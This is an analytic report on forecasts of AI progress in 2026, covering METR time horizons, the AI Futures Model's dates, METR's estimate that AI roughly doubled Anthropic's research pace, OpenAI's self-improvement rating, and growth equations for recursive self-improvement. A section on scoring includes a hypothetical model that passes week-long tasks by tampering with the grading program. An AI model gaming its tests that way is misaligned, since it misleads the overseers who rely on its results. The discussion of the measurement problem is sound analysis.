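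The faster trend may not last either. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* links the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could expand this training very quickly because they started with small amounts. They can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets, so the post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

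That slowdown has not shown up so far. On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes just over two doublings, which again gives spring 2027, counting from Astra's release in September.

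Cotra's own forecast shows that such an extrapolation can easily miss. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with her 80th percentile at around 40 hours. A horizon of one work week in November would be at that 80th percentile. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks of her forecast, and by March she thought the forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

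For AI research, Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long projects by mid-2028. METR's figures allow a rough check. Over the roughly 27 months from March 2026 to mid-2028, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about ten working months if it doubled every four months, or to a little under two if it doubled every 196 days. AI could therefore meet the mid-2028 date without the trend speeding up, provided that success on METR's tasks carries over to real research projects.

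### How good is the yardstick?

METR has few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. In January it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. At four months per doubling, that is more than a year of uncertainty from one model's score. A line through many models averages out some of the error, but the newest models have the most influence on any recent doubling time. Lee reports that Rein himself calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

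When the tasks run out, some forecasters convert another measure into hours, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into a single score. Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to the work week in the November reports, so the conversion seems to have stayed accurate for at least one more step.

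A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an employee. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β), so it is a quarter as long if β is 1. Mythos Preview roughly fits this ratio, with an 80% horizon of 4 hours, according to Naam, and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A factor of four is two doublings, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% should make the forecast date about eight months later. Requiring 95% would make it about 17 months later, although the curve is least reliable at such extremes.

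Cheating makes the scores even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues list it among the remaining weaknesses of AI systems. Suppose a model attempts ten week-long tasks, completes four properly, passes three by tampering with the program that marks them, and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if the testers count the three tampered tasks as successes, 40% if they count them as failures, and 57% if they exclude them. The model's horizon is above a week if the testers accept or exclude those tasks, but below a week if they count them as failures.

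The most serious objection is Naam's, about tasks that a computer can mark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's own researchers list several ways their tasks differ from real work. The AI doesn't have to deal with other agents, it rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and few tasks punish a mistake. He also argues that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own circle, and concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, because a model that fails well-defined tasks is unlikely to manage vague ones, so the measurements at least show which models are not ready. But the objection does weaken the case for inferring a date for automated research from a task horizon.

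Researchers can partly measure how much the kind of task matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are especially easy to check. On a random selection of internal tasks at AI companies, it estimates a horizon a half to a third as long as METR's, with no sign that this gap is growing quickly. Naam finds a much larger gap. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By his comparison, horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

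OpenAI's percentages help explain the disagreement. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks lasting two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks lasting four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

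The horizon at OpenAI grew almost as fast as METR's trend at one success rate and hardly at all at the other. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but the result agrees with Naam's finding of slow growth at 80%. This pattern could arise if many failures come from unclear instructions or broken tools, which affect short tasks as well as long ones. OpenAI's agents also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

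The gap between tests and real work may therefore delay the dates without invalidating the trend. Even a hundredfold gap would take fewer than seven doublings to close, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam believes, so does the delay. The 50% trend is also the wrong one to extend for jobs that need near-perfect reliability on short tasks.

### The AI Futures Model

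A time horizon alone can't show what happens once AI starts to speed up its own development, so the AI Futures Project built its model to include that feedback.

The model's central quantity is "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds a method that gets the same result with half as much, its effective compute rises fourfold. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at coding and at research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments. Better coding speeds up experiments, and better taste makes each one more useful. Both make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. Hardware growth also raises effective compute, but it is not part of this feedback loop.

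To get a date, the forecasters must decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They first used METR's horizon to set this requirement, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend should steepen as effective compute grows, and the dates depend heavily on the answer. The team therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

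The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here D is the doubling time in months, U is the uplift an automated coder would give, and u is the uplift today. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a doubling time of five months, a present uplift of 2 and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus one had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

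The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which is uncertain. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR's study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With 1.2 the date becomes spring 2029, and with 1.04 it becomes spring 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months instead of five would move Kokotajlo's date to November 2027. All of these inputs had some support in August, and they give dates more than two and a half years apart.

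The team's overall forecasts were spread almost as widely. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 10% date was June 2027 and his 90% date was October 2070. The forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible.

The team found it somewhat encouraging that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates. But all three methods feed into the same model of what happens next, and the same people chose the inputs while knowing roughly what date they expected. The similar dates are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if three separate teams had produced them.

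### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues used it to work out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%. On 10 November the team published new calculations, this time for the superhuman AI researcher.

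| Method | What it extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research, at the recent rate of progress with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of the company's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
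| Uplift per index point | How much extra uplift each further ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Growth after AI research begins to accelerate itself through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste come from calculating with and without uncertainty in the inputs. For uplift per index point, the later date comes from accepting workers' reports of how much AI helped them over the past year. The earlier date comes from assuming that AI gave no meaningful help twelve months ago, so the whole speed-up happened within the past year and is therefore steeper.

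Filtering the full model means running it many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Most of those runs reach the superhuman researcher within months, because they start with AI that already has good research taste and then add feedback. When the team also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that the first filter kept.

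After weighing these results, every member of the team settled on 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

The filtered result deserves the least confidence. If an observation falls in the 4% tail of a model, the model's inputs may have had unusual values, or the model may be wrong. Filtering assumes that the inputs fully explain the mismatch. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and published some possible ones, but they called the work highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The plain extrapolations of research taste and automation levels therefore deserve more weight, even though they leave out feedback. But most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or its staff's impressions, so their agreement about 2027 would be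 much weaker evidence if those were misleading.

### What do the revisions say about the method?

The team has changed its dates repeatedly since April 2025. In the original scenario, AI would pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-writers. The post's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", because the scenario ran somewhat faster than its writers' median forecasts. A detailed scenario is also less likely than its general outline. In AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to one of the scenario's claims about what goals the AI would adopt.

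| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

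Some of these changes came more from how AI was measured than from AI itself. The AI Futures Project attributes its April revision partly to METR's new set of tasks and partly to newly tested models, including Opus 4.6. The November change was large even by the team's standards. In August, Lifland gave only a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027. In November, he thought a harder milestone was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027.

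One such surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, since events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. It is more revealing that all three revisions in 2026 made the forecast earlier. If a forecast already uses all the available evidence, the next revision should be as likely to make it later as earlier, so this pattern suggests that the team was reacting too slowly, though three revisions is a small sample. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi makes this criticism of forecasters in general, saying they should have made much of this change months before because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace.

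The accuracy of *AI 2027* also depends on the measure used. In August the team judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. By November, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of it. But *AI 2027* projected that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and the latest measurements put this time horizon at about a week. If both observations are right, AI is speeding up research at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed was necessary. Forecasters could then no longer infer the speed of research from the time horizon, or the reverse, without a new estimate of how the two are related.

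### Replies to the update

Thezvi agrees with the direction of the November changes but not with their size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only one possibility. He notes that with exponential growth, small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

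Others doubt the evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of intelligence-explosion scenarios who complained that METR's report on Anthropic "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more alarmed, also wanted much more concrete evidence, of better quality.

In the typical run that survives the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. An outsider can check this assumption, and METR's measurements of 20 November bear on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that depends heavily on research taste, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kind of test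 and said the result didn't surprise him.

However, Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Picking the best idea from a list is easier than thinking of a good one, so both results could be right. The models METR tested were also public, and the ones Anthropic uses internally may be better. But if AI still can't design a test that METR's researchers would want to use, February 2027 looks too early, and the extrapolation of research taste to July or September 2027 probably also starts from too high a level.

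## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Anthropic's AI models now seem to improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mostly because AI helps develop them. This estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to move their dates to 2027. No other outside group has published such a close study of this question inside an AI company. But METR is far from certain of the figure, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

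METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Thezvi, the team could see, among other things, test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, gains in algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. The team also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

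The unreleased models matter because outsiders can't test them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

### Measuring the pace with an index

METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's original index works like an exam board that has to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumes that

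expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Harder tests can then join the index without breaking the series.

The pace of progress is the number of points gained per year. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's gain would have taken between 18 and 34 months.

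The points have no natural meaning. A gain of ten points near the top of the scale may help a researcher more or less than ten points lower down, and "twice as fast" would become a different multiple if Epoch stretched one end of the scale. Treating the steps as equal is a convention, and one reason for it is that scores rose in a fairly straight line for years, but that doesn't show that equal steps are equal gains in intelligence.

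The result also depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card (safety document) for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's other estimates, which go considerably lower.

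| What the estimate includes | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| The earlier estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

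The result also depends on when the analyst decides the faster period began. Anthropic published a similar calculation for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company estimated that growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster period started with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it started one model later, with Opus 4.6. A few months of scores can't give a very precise estimate, and METR's full year of data is a clear improvement.

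### Is Anthropic catching up?

The figure of 1.4 for all developers is the hardest of these results to explain. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are less reliable than Anthropic's and the higher figure could be right.

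Thezvi suggests that part of Anthropic's steeper line may also come from the company catching up with OpenAI after having fewer resources and other priorities. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the public index, but Epoch now finds their latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, almost level. Catching up would be real progress at Anthropic, but it wouldn't mean that the whole field had sped up.

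The history of the public index gives this some support. Epoch AI found that the best score by any company began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's baseline for Anthropic, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025, falls almost entirely within that faster period. If Anthropic kept up with the leaders during that time, its pace has now doubled a second time, but if it lagged, some of the doubling is the first speedup reaching it late. Epoch's best public scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is close to the rate since 2024, with no sign of a second doubling.

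Catching up can't be the whole explanation, however. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the three internal models as better than any public model, so Anthropic had no better public model to copy. OpenAI may have equally good models that it hasn't released, and a study of unreleased models at both companies would help settle the matter. Until someone does one, 1.4 deserves nearly as much attention as 1.9.

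METR also acknowledges that the index mostly contains tasks whose results are easy to check, but sees reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration too. A German translation of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes evidence that some growth rates rose again recently and that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

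### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. The pace has risen by 90% on the index figure, so AI alone would have raised it by 72%, to about 1.7 times the old rate. Everything else alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old rate. The Haiku system card also gives 1.7, but this is a coincidence, because the card's figure covers acceleration from every cause.

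One of METR's firmest findings is that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute still grew, but its growth didn't speed up the way growth in the scores did. This matters because more computing power has been the usual reason for better models.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have raised the pace. Rodriguez accepts that any of these may have started the acceleration but argues that they can't explain why it has lasted. This argument works well for a single breakthrough, which raises scores once, after which progress continues at its old rate. It is weaker against several breakthroughs in a row, which could keep progress fast for a year without AI's help. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and its figure of 80% applies only to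 the pace in October 2026.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. In the part that remains public, staff described large gains from AI and said it mainly assists researchers rather than making important advances by itself. Both statements fit the conclusion, but neither is enough to establish 80%. METR's researchers still disagree among themselves, and they say much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

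Anthropic's reaction gives a little extra support. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces in full, Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A report of fast progress arguably suited Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised the company, saying that its public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR is therefore unlikely to have been trying to please its host.

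METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data or the computing power available for training and experiments. The team changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and says it isn't confident in this finding.

### Why can workers report a twelvefold gain when progress only doubles?

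In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain from Claude Mythos 5. If these reports are even roughly right, it may seem odd that models are improving only twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true. Of the two parts of effective compute, AI can help researchers with the software, but the training compute depends mostly on money and chips. Suppose that software used to contribute s to the yearly growth in effective compute, and training compute contributed c. Total growth was s + c. To double the total without faster growth in training compute, software's contribution must rise to

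2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

which is 2 + c/s times its old value. If software and training compute used to contribute equally, software progress must triple. If software contributed twice as much, it must become 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental computing power. With the same computing power, doubling the rate of software progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, so her range of two to three times the old rate implies a labour uplift of roughly four to nine.

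The required uplift also rises with time. When researchers work faster, they use up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. In the past, the company could offset this by hiring, but its staff can't grow twice as fast for long, so help from AI must keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests the uplift is now perhaps tenfold, close to what the staff reported.

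The same calculation applies to the 1.7-fold acceleration attributed to AI in METR's figures. If software and training compute contribute equally, software progress must become 2.4 times as fast to produce that acceleration. Squaring 2.4 gives a labour uplift of nearly six, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Taking 1.7 as the labour uplift would greatly underestimate how much AI must be helping each researcher.

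The agreement between Cotra's tenfold and the staff's twelvefold is weaker evidence than it looks, because her result depends heavily on the weight her model gives labour relative to experiments. In the model, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour if the two have equal weights of 0.5, less than five times as much if labour's weight is 0.7, and 39 times as much if it is 0.3. Nobody has measured the weight well enough to rule out either 0.3 or 0.7.

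The staff reports are also poor evidence. METR gave them very little weight because people answered the polls with little effort and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those programmers used much weaker models, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason not to trust people's impressions of their own speed.

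Researchers polled about how much AI speeds up their work could honestly overstate it if they think mainly about the tasks that AI transformed. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times faster at four-fifths of the work and doesn't help with the rest. Work that used to take ten hours now takes two hours for the part AI can't help with and 40 minutes for the rest. The researcher is less than four times as fast overall, but could report "12" in the poll.

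### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra explains it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is plausibly the cause. An increase in computing power alone doesn't count.

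In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading METR's main report, Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.

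*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how quickly Anthropic's position then changed in the documents for its share sale. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in a new version on 10 November it said that it had. But the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that this model probably had not. The statements are compatible because Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Its declaration is therefore partly a forecast and shouldn't count as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

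McCandlish promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which criticises the essay, quotes him as saying that AI can't yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future". Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check whether it keeps such promises.

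### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic published another measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. The company sorts its AI research and development into levels by how much of the work Claude does. At the fourth level, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise it. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. A model might overrate the contribution of another copy of itself, or the raters might become more generous as the models improve. People could check this by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

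The share of work that Claude leads also differs from its share of progress. Suppose the 26% had all been human working time and Claude now did it without supervision. People could then spend all their time on the remaining 74%, and the team would work about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). That is far below the four- to ninefold uplift that Cotra's model requires. If her model is about right, most of the gain must come from Claude's help with work that people still lead, which matches what the staff told METR.

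The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of how much AI speeds up research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Writing code may have been the slow step in some projects, but in others it was deciding what to build or waiting for an experiment to finish.

### OpenAI's research intern and its latest model

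OpenAI doesn't publish an estimate comparable to METR's, so its progress is harder to judge. When it announced its automated research intern in September, the company said "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

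In October, the agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of this length. If people still had to help with half of those successes, the agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks alone. Agents with that record could still be very useful if checking their results takes less time than doing the work, because a company can run thousands of copies and discard most of what they produce.

On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given a publicly released model that rating. It judged that GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, did not reach the threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman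 research agent or a sustained fivefold speedup in developing new generations of models. OpenAI may have changed these definitions since.

By that definition, a model rated High could still speed up progress only modestly. If every researcher gains one equally productive assistant, labour doubles. In Cotra's model, software progress then becomes 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast if software and training compute contribute equally. GPT-6.2 Astra may do much better than this minimum, but the rating alone is not evidence that OpenAI's progress has doubled.

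Thezvi describes the five tests that OpenAI used:

- finding out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that makes a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improving an already trained model at one task, with a fixed budget of time and computing power
- building a model from competition data and making predictions on examples it hasn't seen

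The third test showed a very large jump, which thezvi takes as a sign of how quickly AI can go from slightly useful to very useful at a task. He thinks the five tests don't give a full picture but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. All five have a fairly clear measure of success, and none tests whether the model can decide which research question is worth a month of a team's time.

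The capability index may also miss the abilities that matter most for research. Astra scored only slightly higher than Sol on OpenAI's version of the index, though it did much better on several other tests and only Astra reached High. Such a gap in the index could make METR's estimate for Anthropic too high or too low.

### Evidence of a smaller effect

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether agents could do research whose answer nobody had published. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

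This is a better test of research judgement than a benchmark with an answer key, because the judges knew the problem thoroughly and could recognise work that looked finished but wasn't good. But they may have favoured their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. The experiment also predates the models that matter most here, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4. Its result is still compatible with METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by assisting people, because agents that do all the engineering and then reach poor conclusions would be excellent assistants to people who can supply the judgement.

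In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam objected that OpenAI's chart of its agents' performance on real research tasks was flat, even though benchmark scores had kept rising. OpenAI's later figures show that he was too pessimistic about how often agents succeed at longer tasks, but they support his view of agents' reliability. Both sets of figures came out before GPT-6.2 Astra.

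A company with unreliable agents could still speed up its research if mistakes are quick to catch. Testing a faster training program takes minutes, so a researcher can throw away nine failures and keep the tenth attempt. A subtle error in an experiment that runs for three weeks wastes much more time. How far Naam's finding limits the pace probably depends on the mix of these two kinds of work, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published.

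Economists have found a similar gap between activity and results among software developers generally. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Somebody has to review extra code, test it and decide that users want it before it becomes a release. AI companies face the same kind of limit when ideas have to wait for experiments, though they have more money, stronger models and staff who know how to use them. The figures from Demirer and colleagues predate the autumn's models and measure ordinary software rather than AI research, so they can't show that METR's estimate is wrong. But they make it more plausible that Anthropic's staff could feel 12 times as productive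 while the company's models improve only 1.4 or 2 times as fast.

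## Could AI research that runs itself keep accelerating?

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, that pace could level off or keep rising. Which happens depends on a feedback loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce, which then makes better AI.

AI could make the research workforce very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.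 OpenAI would also have to stop serving customers to use all that computing power for research.

Chip-making has had such a loop for decades, because better chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be different because AI may take over more and more of the tasks, so each improvement would speed up more of the process.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the loop with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much a company gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let L be research labour. Then

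growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort. If a company doubles its researchers, A can grow by a factor of 2^r before progress falls back to its old rate.

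Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discussed this kind of software feedback in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, their estimates and earlier ones suggest that software progress does not accelerate unless the number of researchers grows.

When research is fully automated, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A takes less time than the last when r is above 1, because λ is then larger than β, and more time when r is below 1.

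The following example uses invented numbers.

| Assumed values | First doubling of A | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months |

Automation could still cause a large jump in the pace of research in the second case, because millions of AI systems would start doing research at about the same time. The value of r only determines whether the pace rises or falls after that.

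In the first case, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take less than eight years in total, so in the equation A becomes infinite within that time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality before then, just as exponential population growth eventually ends when food runs out. Chan and colleagues likewise say that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows whether those limits would stop progress after a tenfold improvement or a millionfold one.

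Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. In Ord's example, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, so doublings keep getting shorter but A stays finite at every date. A few shortening doublings would fit either pattern, so we couldn't tell from them which one we were in.

### Where do the estimates of r come from?

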